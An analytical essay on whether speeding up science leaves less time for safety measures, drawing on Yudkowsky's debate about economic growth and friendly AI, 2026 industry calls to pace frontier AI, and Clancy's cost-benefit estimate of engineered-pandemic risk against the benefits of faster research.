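Many safety mechanisms need both research and politics. Suppose research will produce a danger in 11 years, and protection against it would be ready in 10.5. If research becomes 10% faster, the danger arrives in 10 years. Protection that depends only on research is then ready in about 9.5 years, still in time. Protection that depends only on politics still takes 10.5 years and is half a year late. If the work is half research and half politics, done one after the other, the protection is ready at almost exactly the same time as the danger. A fund could therefore speed up all safety research and still leave us less well protected.

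### Whether safety work has to be done in sequence

Two kinds of research may not speed up equally. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that slower economic growth might be good news for this reason. He described a race between friendly AI (FAI), whose goals are good for people, and unfriendly AI. He thought friendly AI would require deep theory, with each insight building on the last, so adding researchers wouldn't speed it up much. He expected people who ignored safety to be able to work on many pieces in parallel and to benefit more from computing power.

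Suppose friendly AI requires 15 insights in a row, each of which takes two years however many people work on it, so it will be ready in 30 years. Suppose unfriendly AI requires 40,000 years of labour in total, which 1,000 researchers could finish in 40 years. Friendly AI would then be ready ten years before unfriendly AI. If a richer world hires twice as many researchers for both projects, unfriendly AI takes only 20 years, while friendly AI still takes 30.

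Yudkowsky was asking whether a good person should take opportunities to help growth or avoid them. He wasn't proposing to slow the economy deliberately, which he thought would achieve very little and could be risky. He had some ideas for raising growth, including a network of robotic electric cars, but was reluctant to publish them in case they worked.

Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that safety work has to be done in sequence. In his example, unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000. The world does 10 units a year on the first and 1 on the second. Without economic growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If growth raises both kinds of work by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35. Safety researchers have done only about 100 of their 2,000 units by then in either case, but with growth the world has 65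 fewer years in which something might change the balance.

The safety field might grow for its own reasons, as more people hear about the danger. If its work grew by 10% a year in a stagnant economy, it would finish in about 56 years, long before unfriendly AI arrived. With 5% economic growth, unfriendly AI would arrive when safety researchers had done only about 320 units of work, or about 1,300 if the economy's growth were added to the field's own. This argument seems stronger than Yudkowsky's, because social movements clearly take time to grow, while nobody knows how much of AI safety has to be done in sequence.

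Yudkowsky's argument also depends on how growth affects each researcher. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply published later that month, argues that economic growth without much population growth should help work that has to be done in sequence. Each person would get more done in a career, so fewer projects would have to pass from an experienced researcher to a beginner. Robotic cars, for example, would give researchers more time to think. In the example with 15 insights, if everyone worked 10% faster, friendly AI would take 27.3 years and unfriendly AI 36.4, so friendly AI would still come first, by about nine years instead of ten.

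A progress fund can help existing scientists work faster by cutting paperwork, or it can support larger budgets or easier visas, which mostly add scientists. If Yudkowsky was right about safety research, funders worried about AI should prefer cutting paperwork.

Although Christiano himself doubted the long-run value of progress, he objected that Yudkowsky's argument needed too many things to be true at once. The kind of AI people build has to determine the future, and it has to arrive fairly soon. Success has to depend mainly on a theory of stable goals, and that theory has to be difficult mainly because it requires a long sequence of insights. A little extra growth today also has to make AI work noticeably more parallel. Christiano gave each of these claims at most an even chance, and all of them together less than 1%. Yudkowsky replied that almost anything, including the moon landing, looks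 unlikely if you divide it into enough steps, and that some of these steps were much more likely than Christiano thought.

Christiano's other objection is harder to answer. He argued that economic growth speeds up most of what people are trying to do more than it speeds up wars, accidents and the depletion of resources. A faster-growing world should therefore reach any given technology after fewer wars. Its decision-makers should also be better educated, because they can learn more in a lifetime of the same length. Yudkowsky asked how any of this would lead to better AI. Christiano suggested that someone deciding whether to run a dangerous system might be more likely to make the correct choice and wait. Yudkowsky answered that growth would also bring that decision forward and leave less time to think about it.

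Dai and Christiano both pointed to events that don't speed up when research does, so faster research means fewer of them happen before a dangerous technology arrives. That could mean fewer treaties, which is bad, but also fewer wars, which is good. The objection to progress funds is incomplete if it counts only the treaties. For engineered pandemics, the lost treaties and laws may well matter more than the avoided wars, since a terrorist group doesn't need a war between great powers to release a virus. It is much less clear which matters more for military AI.

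Slower economic growth doesn't always mean slower research. One commenter pointed out that a cold war between the United States and China would slow growth but accelerate research on military technology, and Yudkowsky agreed. By the end of the discussion, both he and Dai were less certain that slower growth was good, though neither had given up the idea.

### Whether people would have used the time

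In 2013 Yudkowsky imagined safety research as mainly theoretical, so an extra decade would help even if nobody yet had a powerful AI to study. Amodei thinks safety researchers need powerful models to work on. He says a pause made little sense in 2023, because that year's models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any serious way. He compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

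If Amodei is right, it matters whether the fund shortens the time before a warning or the time after it. Suppose the first convincing warning of a danger would come in 2040 and the danger itself in 2045. A one-off advance of one year moves them to 2039 and 2044, so people still have five years to respond. A lasting speed-up of 10% shortens the gap to about four and a half years. If people would have ignored the danger until the warning, they lose very little preparation time from the one-off advance, but the lasting speed-up makes it harder to finish a response that takes five years.

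Governments often wait for a warning before acting, and the US government has shifted research money after past biological crises. But there may be no warning, because a novel virus might itself be the first clear evidence that someone could make it. Preparation for dangers like this has to start early, so even a one-off speedup in research takes away useful time.

Some delays would also fail to improve safety, or even reduce it. One reader of Yudkowsky's post argued that if Charles Babbage had built his mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, programmers would have started thinking about AI safety much earlier, when machines were still weak. If a delay holds back ideas while computers keep improving, the first dangerous program could run on far more powerful hardware. Another reader worried that slow growth would make society more bitter and less cooperative, which could easily undo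 the benefit of a few extra years, since treaties require some trust.

Competition also makes delay less useful. The reply that favoured delay in synthetic biology expressed much less certainty about AI, because other countries would develop the technology anyway and might take less care. If a donor declines to fund better science in the United States, a laboratory elsewhere may still make a dangerous discovery just as soon. Declining then adds little safety, and Americans lose some of the benefits of faster research. But this is a weaker defence of funding research that others wouldn't have done for many years.

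*The basic argument*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that faster science would also speed up the response to new dangers. Faster science helps when the response comes from research, but it would have done little to speed up the AI Act.

A rough calculation shows how a small loss of time might matter. Suppose we know so little about when a political safety mechanism will be ready that we treat every date from ten years before a dangerous technology to ten years after it as equally likely. Bringing the technology forward by 29 days, as in the biology example, makes the mechanism too late in about 0.4% of cases. If being late adds ten percentage points to the chance of an existential catastrophe, the fund adds 0.04 points. That is tiny compared with most estimates of the danger, but far larger than the one-in-a-billion risk that would cancel out the benefit of a one-year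 advance in a billion-year future. Someone who cares about the distant future therefore can't dismiss the objection merely because little time is lost. They have to show that the fund's protective effects are at least as large as the risk it adds.

### The 2026 calls to slow down AI

People in the AI industry now make a version of this argument about their own work. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement claiming that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted the ability to slow down later and were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

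They asked for government help because a company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view in the industry that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no lab could risk starting one alone. In a joint statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), legislators behind three state AI laws called for the companies to act together immediately, under an agreed framework that would control the pace until progress on safety had clearly overtaken progress on capabilities.

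In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei went further than the employees' statement and said that companies must slow down. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that their governments then try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. He wanted voluntary standards in the meantime because "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly" (quoted in the Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, 2026).

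Other AI leaders supported him, but the governments he needed were less willing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China. The two governments did later agree to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

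Supporters of a slowdown also disagree about how much time they need. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called for legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, but rejected a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland replied that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thought the American lead was larger than Amodei assumed, and wanted him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country.

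These calls are good evidence that many people close to a dangerous technology believe they need more time and know how they would use it. They are weaker evidence against a progress fund, because they concern only AI, which a general science grant affects only slightly. Amodei started out as a biologist and hopes AI will cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, so he presumably does not want medicine to slow down. Someone could consistently sign the employees' statement and give money to improve grant review. To oppose the grant because it leaves safety less time, they would need to think that biology, or some other field that depends on academic research, was also moving too fast for its safeguards.

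## A worked estimate for biology

Biology is the field where a progress fund seems most likely to make danger arrive sooner. In a report first drafted in 2023 and revised in 2024, Clancy tried to work out whether the benefits would still outweigh that danger. The one danger he considers is that small groups or even individuals will become able to cause pandemics much deadlier than natural ones. His answer depends mostly on whether such a pandemic could end civilisation, and on whose forecasts of that we believe.

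### A year without science

Clancy adapts the one-year pause in research that Jones and Summers imagined. In his version, only science (research into how the world works) stops, while companies keep developing products from existing knowledge.

Almost nobody notices a one-year pause in science at first. Decades later, people are slightly poorer and less healthy than they would have been without it, and they never catch up. But the pause also delays the start of the time of perils by a year, so people spend one year less in it. If people are better off overall without the pause, an extra year of science is worth having.

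Clancy begins with a simple version of the estimate for one family. A parent knows that from the day her child is born, everyone will face an extra chance d of dying each year in an engineered pandemic. By pausing science, she can spare her child one year of this danger. If the child dies, the grandchild will never be born, so the expected loss from that year is 2dU, where U is the value of one lifetime.

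Science takes so long to pay off that only the grandchild benefits. If it makes the grandchild's life better by a fraction x through higher income and y through better health, the gain is about (x + y)U. The cost and the gain are equal when

d = (x + y)/2.

Clancy puts x at 0.125% and y at 0.261%, which gives a break-even of about 0.2%. If the perils kill more than one person in 500 each year, the parent should pause science. He doubts that x and y are wrong by more than a factor of two, so the break-even probably lies between 0.1% and 0.4%.

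A parent who also cares about her great-grandchildren should accept more danger. Including them adds one more lifetime to the possible loss, but also one more life that science improves, so the break-even rises to 2(x + y)/3, or about 0.26%. With each further generation, it gets closer to 0.39%. This reasoning holds only if the benefits of science last and some people survive to enjoy them.

### What a year of science adds

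In the full model, Clancy measures a person's welfare in a given year as

u = 2 + ln(income ÷ today's income).

A year of healthy life today is therefore worth 2 units, and a 1% rise in income is worth about 0.01. Saving one year of life does as much good as giving 200 people 1% more income for a year.

To estimate the effect on income, he assumes that technology raises income by 1% a year, about half of US growth per person. He then uses patents to estimate how much of this depends on science. About a quarter of patents cite a scientific paper, and these tend to be more valuable than others, so he credits them with 30% of technological progress. He credits another 50% to inventions with an indirect link, such as software that runs on advanced chips. He assumes that a year's pause would halve progress in the directly linked group and cut it by a fifth in the indirectly linked one:

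30% × 50% + 50% × 20% = 25%.

A one-year pause therefore leaves people 0.25% poorer in every later year. Clancy admits that the halving is somewhat arbitrary. It reflects his view, which he explained to 80,000 Hours, that science replenishes the ideas inventors draw on, but that they could keep inventing for a year using existing ones.

The effect on health is harder to estimate. Global life expectancy has risen by about four months a year for decades. Clancy attributes half of that gain directly to science and another 6% to the income that science creates, for a total of 56%, so a one-year pause in science would set health progress back by about seven months.

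The timing matters as much as the size of the gain. Clancy estimates that science takes about 20 years to become useful technology in rich countries, and that the technology takes another 54 years to reach the average person in the world. He bases the 54 years on how far global income and life expectancy lag behind those of the leading scientific countries. The benefits therefore arrive after about 74 years, while the danger arrives after only 15 because a pandemic can cross borders in weeks.

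Over 74 years, the world could change so much that past trends would no longer predict the effects of science. Clancy puts the chance of this at 2% a year. That includes 1.6% for AI that transforms society, 0.3% for some other break in economic growth, and 0.08% for human extinction from causes other than AI. He also uses the 2% as his discount rate. The chance that today's trends will last until the benefits arrive is 0.98⁷⁴, or about 22%.

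### What the forecasters expected

Clancy takes his estimates of the danger from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the organisers' review, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 169 people took part. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events over short periods. For engineered pandemics, Clancy uses the answers of up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts.

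The experts and superforecasters first made forecasts alone. They then debated within their own groups, and later in mixed groups, revising their forecasts as they went. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, so on some questions the organisers rewarded people for correctly predicting other participants' answers.

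The table shows the median forecasts for 2100.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of people within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| An engineered pathogen causes human extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

To get yearly death rates from these answers, Clancy first adjusts for the possibility that AI or some other disaster changes the world before 2100. He then looks for the year in which a sudden rise in danger would fit the forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and settles on 2038 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the experts. Finally, he assumes that a pandemic that kills between 1% and 10% of people kills 2% on average, and that a larger one kills 20% unless it kills everyone.

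The perils add 0.0021 percentage points to each person's yearly chance of death on the superforecasters' figures, and 0.0385 points, about 18 times as much, on the experts' figures. More than half of the 0.0385 points comes from the possibility of extinction.

The forecasts are only weak evidence that a time of perils is coming. The experts forecast that the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic will roughly double after 2030, but this increase is small compared with the disagreement among them, and there were only 14 experts.

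### If civilisation survives

Clancy first uses two models to count the deaths without giving any special weight to extinction. In the simple one, better health permanently raises the population's growth rate, which makes science look extremely valuable. In the other, which he considers more realistic, the same number of people are born each year whatever happens to science, and further medical gains become harder to achieve.

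The table gives the return on a dollar spent on science, measured in Open Philanthropy's unit, which is the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

| | Simple model | More realistic health |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No added danger | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters' danger | 326 | 68 |
| Experts' danger | 239 | 48 |
| Added yearly mortality at which science breaks even | 0.15% | 0.13% |

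Even on the experts' figures, the danger reduces the value of science by only about 30%. To cancel out all of that value, engineered pandemics would have to kill an average of about 11 or 12 million people a year at today's population, slightly more than *The Economist*'s estimate of 10 million excess deaths from Covid-19 in 2021.

The start date of the perils makes little difference here. If they would start next year unless we paused science, the break-even in the simple model would fall from 0.15% to 0.13%. The assumption that life carries on afterwards much as before matters more. A pandemic that kills everyone also destroys whatever the future would have been worth after today's trends end, and these returns don't include that value.

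### When everyone could die

Clancy measures the value of the future in world-years, where one world-year is the welfare of everyone alive today over one year. In the more realistic health model, using the superforecasters' estimate of the danger, an extra year of science is worth about 0.030 world-years, or eleven days of life for everyone.

Bringing the perils forward by a year also adds one year of extinction risk. If that risk is e and the future is worth F world-years, the expected loss is about eF. Faster science stops being worthwhile when this loss equals the gain, which gives a useful shortcut:

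F = value of a year of science ÷ yearly extinction risk.

The superforecasters' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk of 0.00016%, or one in 625,000, during the perils. Dividing 0.030 by 0.0000016 gives about 19,000 world-years. The experts' forecasts imply a risk of 0.02286%, or about one in 4,400. At that risk, a year of science is worth only 0.021 world-years, and dividing this by 0.0002286 gives a little over 90 world-years. Clancy's exact results are close.

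| Yearly extinction risk | Simple model | More realistic health |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters: 0.00016% | 90,964 world-years | 18,967 world-years |
| Experts: 0.02286% | 472 world-years | 95 world-years |

If we think the future is worth more than the threshold in the table, we should prefer to pause science. The thresholds are too low because Clancy calculates the extinction loss as if the perils began at once. If they begin in 15 years, there is a 26% chance that the world will have changed completely by then, so the thresholds should be about a third higher. That correction is small compared with the 200-fold gap between the two sets of forecasts.

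On the experts' figures, anyone who expects humanity to have another good century or two should oppose faster science. On the superforecasters' figures, only someone who expects a much longer good future should oppose it. Clancy gives the example of Tyler Cowen, who once said he expected Earth to have billions of people for centuries but not for 50,000 years. If those people were ten times as rich as we are, each of their years would count for about 2.2 of ours, and the 19,000 world-years required on the superforecasters' figures would take fewer than 9,000 years to reach. Cowen might then oppose faster science on either set of forecasts if he was confident of 10,000 such years.

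We can also judge the thresholds by discounting the future. Suppose that after the great change people live much as we do, with incomes growing by 1% a year. Their future is worth 95 world-years if we discount it at 1.4% a year, and 19,000 if we discount it at 0.05%. Most economists would use a rate above 0.05%, which supports funding science if we use the superforecasters' figures. Someone who counts every year of Bostrom's billion-year future equally would conclude the opposite, because even a risk of one in 625,000 would mean an expected loss of 1,600 world-years, about 50,000 times the benefit.

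These comparisons concern whether faster science is net beneficial. In this version of the model, it can't reduce risk on net, because it makes the perils start sooner and does nothing to end them.

### If it is too late to delay the danger

If scientists have already made the discoveries that the perils depend on, pausing science would not delay the perils. In the simple model, the return calculated from the experts' figures then rises from 239 to 305, and science stays worthwhile however dangerous the perils are, unless they kill everyone at once.

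Clancy's own dates partly support this idea. If discoveries usually take 20 years to become technologies, and the perils begin in 15, most of the science behind them should already exist. The lag is only an average, and a dangerous technique might spread faster than a new drug, which needs trials and approval. But it is odd to assume that stopping science today would delay a technology due in 15 years by a full year.

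The most worried experts may also have less reason to oppose faster science than their more moderate colleagues. Clancy tried to fit his model to a set of very pessimistic forecasts and found that they implied a high risk before 2030, about 0.75% a year, and a lower risk afterward. People who expect this seem to think the perils have already started, in which case faster science can't bring them forward.

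### If better science also means better defence

A progress fund might improve defences even while it brings the danger closer. In an appendix, Clancy argues that defenders usually get new technology first because it tends to be expensive at the start. Governments and large companies can pay for it and recruit openly, while somebody planning mass murder has to work in secret with few helpers.

Suppose the number of available technologies grows at an annual rate g, and small groups get each one T years after large organisations do. Large organisations then have (1 + g)^T times as many technologies as small groups. With g at 2% and T at 20 years, they have about 1.5 times as many. If growth rises permanently to 3%, they have 1.8 times as many. Faster science therefore widens the lead of the large organisations, which are the defenders here, as long as T stays the same. But if AI tutoring also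 cut T to ten years, the ratio would fall to 1.3, below the 1.5 from before growth sped up.

Clancy was surprised to find that this kind of argument probably doesn't matter much. A year of science reduces ordinary mortality by about 0.26%, and he assumes it would reduce the yearly danger from the perils by the same proportion. If the world has a 2% chance of changing completely each year, the perils last 50 years on average, so starting them a year early adds about 2% to people's total exposure. To reduce risk overall, the extra science would have to cut the extinction risk in every year by about 2% as well, far more than the 0.26% he assumes.

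A cut of 0.26% offsets only about an eighth of the added risk. It raises the world-year thresholds by about 17%, which moves the lowest from 95 to 111. To offset all of the added risk, research would have to work about eight times as well against engineered pandemics as it does against ordinary causes of death. That is possible for a neglected problem, but there is no particular reason to expect it from a fund that speeds up all research.

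### If research ends the danger

In the estimate so far, the perils could end only if the world changed completely. Clancy also considers the possibility that ordinary research ends them, as in Aschenbrenner's model, where faster growth gets people through the dangerous period sooner. As evidence, he cites the tendency of research money to go to the problems that kill the most people.

He cites work by Bhaven Sampat and colleagues on 107 categories of disease. The NIH's spending on each one in 2008 roughly followed the number of Americans it killed, although no official policy required this. The agency's budgets usually change slowly, but its infectious disease institute received large increases during the AIDS epidemic in the 1980s and again in the 2000s, when the government feared bioterrorism.

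The response to Covid-19 was larger still. Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule found that companies and universities ran more clinical trials than they normally would for a disease with such a high potential death toll. Another group estimated that about 5% of new scientific papers after May 2020 were about the pandemic.

This is good evidence that researchers would turn quickly to the problem of engineered pandemics after a first attack, but weaker evidence that they would solve it. Four decades of funding for AIDS research have produced excellent drugs but no vaccine. The response also depends on humanity surviving the first attack, though both groups of forecasters thought it probably would. On Clancy's figures, the experts expected about 24 engineered pandemics that humanity survives for every one that it doesn't, and the superforecasters expected about 500.

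The forecasters also expected the danger to fall eventually. Assuming AI hasn't transformed the world, the experts put the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic at 0.41% between 2030 and 2050 and 0.13% after that. The superforecasters' estimate drops only from 0.06% to 0.05%. Nobody knows how much of the decline they would credit to research rather than to other causes, such as better policing or international agreements.

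Clancy concludes that faster science would shorten the dangerous period if research is what ends it. But his main calculation concerns a one-off advance in science, which would then make the period start and end earlier without changing its length. The benefit of ending the danger sooner would only cancel the harm of starting it sooner.

### Clancy's 6%

Clancy combines these possibilities into a rough personal estimate. He gives the experts a 25% chance of being right about the scale of the danger. If they are, he thinks there is a 50% chance that the perils still depend on new discoveries in biology, and a 50% chance that faster science can't reduce the extinction risk. Multiplying gives

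0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%,

or about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

The chance that faster science makes extinction more likely is a different figure. Even if the superforecasters are right, faster science can raise extinction risk, but by an amount that Clancy thinks is too small to base decisions on. If his two 50% figures hold whichever group is right, the chance that faster science raises extinction risk is 25%.

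A 6% chance of being wrong could also matter more than a 94% chance of being right if the loss is large enough. Clancy acknowledges this but doesn't calculate the overall expected value, because he distrusts models that go so far beyond historical experience. He prefers to treat speed and safety as separate goals.

The missing calculation gives a less reassuring answer than the 6% suggests. On Clancy's odds, a one-year advance adds an average extinction risk of 6.25% of 0.02286%, or about 0.0014%. Including the superforecasters' much smaller risk hardly changes this. A year of science is worth about 0.028 world-years, averaged over the two sets of forecasts. Dividing that benefit by the added risk gives a threshold of about 2,000 world-years. Somebody who accepts all of Clancy's odds should still oppose faster science if they think the future is worth more than that.

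Distrust of long-range models is reasonable, but it doesn't obviously favour science, because the 74-year wait for the benefits also extends far beyond anything we can test.

### Superforecasters or experts

The threshold depends heavily on the 25% chance that the experts are right. Clancy gives three reasons for preferring the superforecasters.

The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers tended to expect less danger. Among superforecasters, the best fifth put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the worst fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy suggests that people who can predict their opponents' answers probably understand the opposing arguments better, but they may just be good at guessing what a group will think.

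Clancy also suspects that some experts are pessimists by temperament. The third of participants most worried about AI put the chance that an asteroid, supervolcano or other natural event would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.14%, while the least worried third put it at 0.01%. It is hard to see why beliefs about AI should affect estimates of the risk from asteroids. Pessimists might be more likely to choose a career in catastrophic risk, whereas Clancy can think of no reason for optimists to do unusually well in forecasting contests. I find this the most persuasive of the three arguments, though we can't tell from it how much of a 143-fold difference in estimates of extinction risk comes from temperament.

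His last reason is the experts' limited track record. In a 2014 report, specialists estimated how likely various groups were to carry out a biological attack between 2013 and 2022. Their central estimates add up to 2.75 attacks and their lowest to 1.23, but apparently only one occurred.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts had been almost equally accurate on them. Both did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change. Accuracy also had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. These results therefore give us little reason to trust one group over the other about extinction.

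On AI, the superforecasters did worse than the experts. Across four measures of progress, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for the experts. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6%. This matters for biology because Clancy's main reason to expect the perils is that AI could help people do work that now requires years of training.

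In July 2025 the institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. Their median estimate for the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people was 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

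We can't put these figures straight into Clancy's model, because an epidemic that kills 1% of humanity would be about 800 times larger than one that kills 100,000 people. If the danger of every size of pandemic rose fivefold, the experts' added mortality would rise from 0.0385% to about 0.19%, which is above the break-even point even without counting extinction. But if the increase comes from AI, academic biology has less effect on when the danger arrives. The study should therefore raise our fear of engineered pandemics more than our fear of a progress fund.

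A later result favours the superforecasters. The research group Active Site ran a randomised trial of how much language models help people with practical laboratory work. Superforecasters predicted the outcome better than experts in biosecurity or virology did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it may understate how much newer ones can help.

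Together, these results don't justify much confidence in either group. If we give each a 50% chance of being right and keep Clancy's other odds, his 6% becomes 12.5%, and the threshold falls from about 2,000 world-years to about 900.

### Average science and the next grant

Clancy estimates the value of an average year of science, but a fund needs to know what its own grants add. He assumes extra science is as good as average science. The pause in science he models already allows for some difference between the two, since inventors can still turn to older ideas they had neglected.

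Whether a fund's science is worth the danger depends on the ratio of benefits to danger, not on the fund's cost-effectiveness. A cheap reform that produces an extra year's worth of science brings a year's danger along with a year's benefits. If the extra research is half as useful and half as dangerous as average science, the thresholds stay the same. If it is half as useful but just as dangerous, the lowest threshold falls from 95 world-years to about 30. A fund that mainly helps biologists could have a worse ratio than average, because the average includes fields such as materials science that have little to do with pandemics.

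Clancy also leaves out AI, assuming that a science grant changes neither when AI transforms the world nor how well that goes. Any effect is probably small, but so is the superforecasters' estimate of the pandemic risk. If a year of faster science raised the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in 625,000, the estimated harm from extinction risk would double. Faster science could also lower that chance, for example by helping academic AI safety researchers. No one can measure an effect this small, so the 19,000 world-year threshold is much less certain than it looks.

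### If the world changes sooner

The 2% yearly chance of a complete change comes largely from a panel that Open Philanthropy assembled in 2023. Its members put the chance of human-level AI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%. Since then, AI has advanced faster than most participants in the tournament expected, so a higher figure is worth trying. The calculation below uses 5%, but it is approximate and is not Clancy's.

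At 5% a year, the chance that today's trends last until the benefits arrive falls from about 0.22 (0.98⁷⁴) to about 0.02 (0.95⁷⁴). If they last that long, they continue for another 20 years on average instead of 50. The expected benefit therefore shrinks by a factor of at least 25. The danger comes much sooner, so its expected harm falls only to about a third. The added mortality at which faster science breaks even drops from 0.13% a year to about 0.014%. This is still nearly seven times the superforecasters' figure but well below the experts' 0.0385%. On the experts' forecasts, faster science would then do more harm than good even if extinction were impossible.

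That reversal depends heavily on Clancy's assumption that all the benefits arrive in year 74. People in rich countries would start to benefit after about 20 years, and at a discount rate of 5% a year, those early benefits count for much more than later ones. If a tenth of the world's people benefited that soon, the expected benefit would be about two and a half times as large, and the break-even would rise to roughly 0.035%, close to the experts' figure.

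The extinction thresholds also fall. On the superforecasters' forecasts, faster science would be a bad bet if the future were worth more than 500 to 1,400 world-years, down from 19,000. The perils would last only 20 years on average before the world changed, so one extra year would increase people's exposure by 5%. Faster science would have to cut the yearly extinction risk by about 5%, instead of 2%, to reduce the risk overall.

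## Whether understanding progress gives control over its direction

Cutting the yearly extinction risk by 5%, or even 2%, is a lot to expect from a fund that speeds up all research equally. A fund that knew how to speed up protective research in particular could do it more easily. A progress fund might learn this from its own work. The argument is that if it learns what makes research advance, it can later speed up the safe parts and hold back the rest, so even general acceleration gives some control over the direction of research.

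Suppose a fund runs trials with public agencies for ten years and finds that scientists make more breakthroughs when grants last seven years instead of three. It then persuades the agencies to give seven-year grants to vaccine researchers and keep the riskier kinds of virology on three-year grants. This works only if the trials identified real causes and the finding holds for vaccine research as well as for whatever the fund tested. The longer grants must also affect which problems scientists solve, not only how fast they solve them, and people in dangerous fields must not adopt longer grants just as quickly.

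People who want to study progress rarely promise that their work will let anyone control its direction. The Future Fund (2022), a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for project ideas that could improve humanity's long-term prospects. One proposal, *Research on the long-run determinants of civilizational progress*, was to study why industrialisation began when and where it did, why some poor countries catch up with rich ones, and whether science is slowing down. These questions are about the pace of progress, not how to advance one field instead of another. According to Collier and Crawford's exchange, people in progress studies often respond to longtermism by saying that nobody knows what the distant future holds, let alone how to influence it in a controlled way.

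### What makes scientists more productive

The best-known evidence that funding rules affect discovery comes from biology in the United States. Most American academic life scientists depend on NIH grants, which usually last three to five years and pay for a particular project. Review panels often want to see preliminary results before they approve a grant. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to support three projects, and the reviewers advised him to drop the one on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the resulting technique.

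The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, appoints people for about five years instead of funding specific projects. It is lenient at the first review, and keeps paying for two more years if it doesn't renew them. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but relied on ordinary grants. It left out 49 people who had no good match in the other group, and gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI investigators.

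The preferred estimate is that an HHMI appointment led to 39% more papers, and 97% more papers among the most cited 1% in the life sciences. The investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. They moved further from their old topics and worked on newer ones. The two groups' output didn't diverge until four or five years after the appointments.

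HHMI didn't pick its investigators at random, so its judges may have spotted people who were about to branch out anyway. The investigators also had more money, and per dollar they published no more papers than NIH grantees did. Even if the programme caused the whole difference, we can't tell how much came from longer funding rather than from freedom or expert feedback. Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress also warns, in its *Metascience 101*, that funding people rather than projects can favour researchers who already have a reputation.

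HHMI may get more breakthroughs because it doesn't tell scientists what to study. A funder that copied it would give up some control over the direction of research. The freedom that let Capecchi ignore his reviewers would also let a virologist ignore a funder's safety concerns.

Randomised trials could separate the causes. Funders have started running them, but so far mostly to test how they choose projects. At a US medical school, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned 150 research proposals to 142 reviewers, who gave lower scores to very novel proposals and to those closest to their own expertise. Since 2022 the British Academy has awarded its small research grants by lottery among applications that reviewers consider good enough. The UK Metascience Unit, a joint team of the British science ministry and the country's main public research funder, has also started trials, including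 one of distributed peer review.

A trial can quickly show whether a new procedure saves time or changes who wins, but finding out whether the procedure produces better science takes much longer. If the effects take as long to appear as HHMI's did, a trial that made its awards in 2025 will provide little evidence about the quality of the science before about 2030.

Breakthroughs are also rare, so a trial needs many grants. Suppose that one grant in ten leads to a paper in the most cited 1%. A trial would then need about 200 grants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate at the usual 5% significance level, and about 3,800 in each group to detect a 20% improvement. A 20% improvement would be an excellent result for an administrative change, but only very large agencies could run a trial big enough to detect it.

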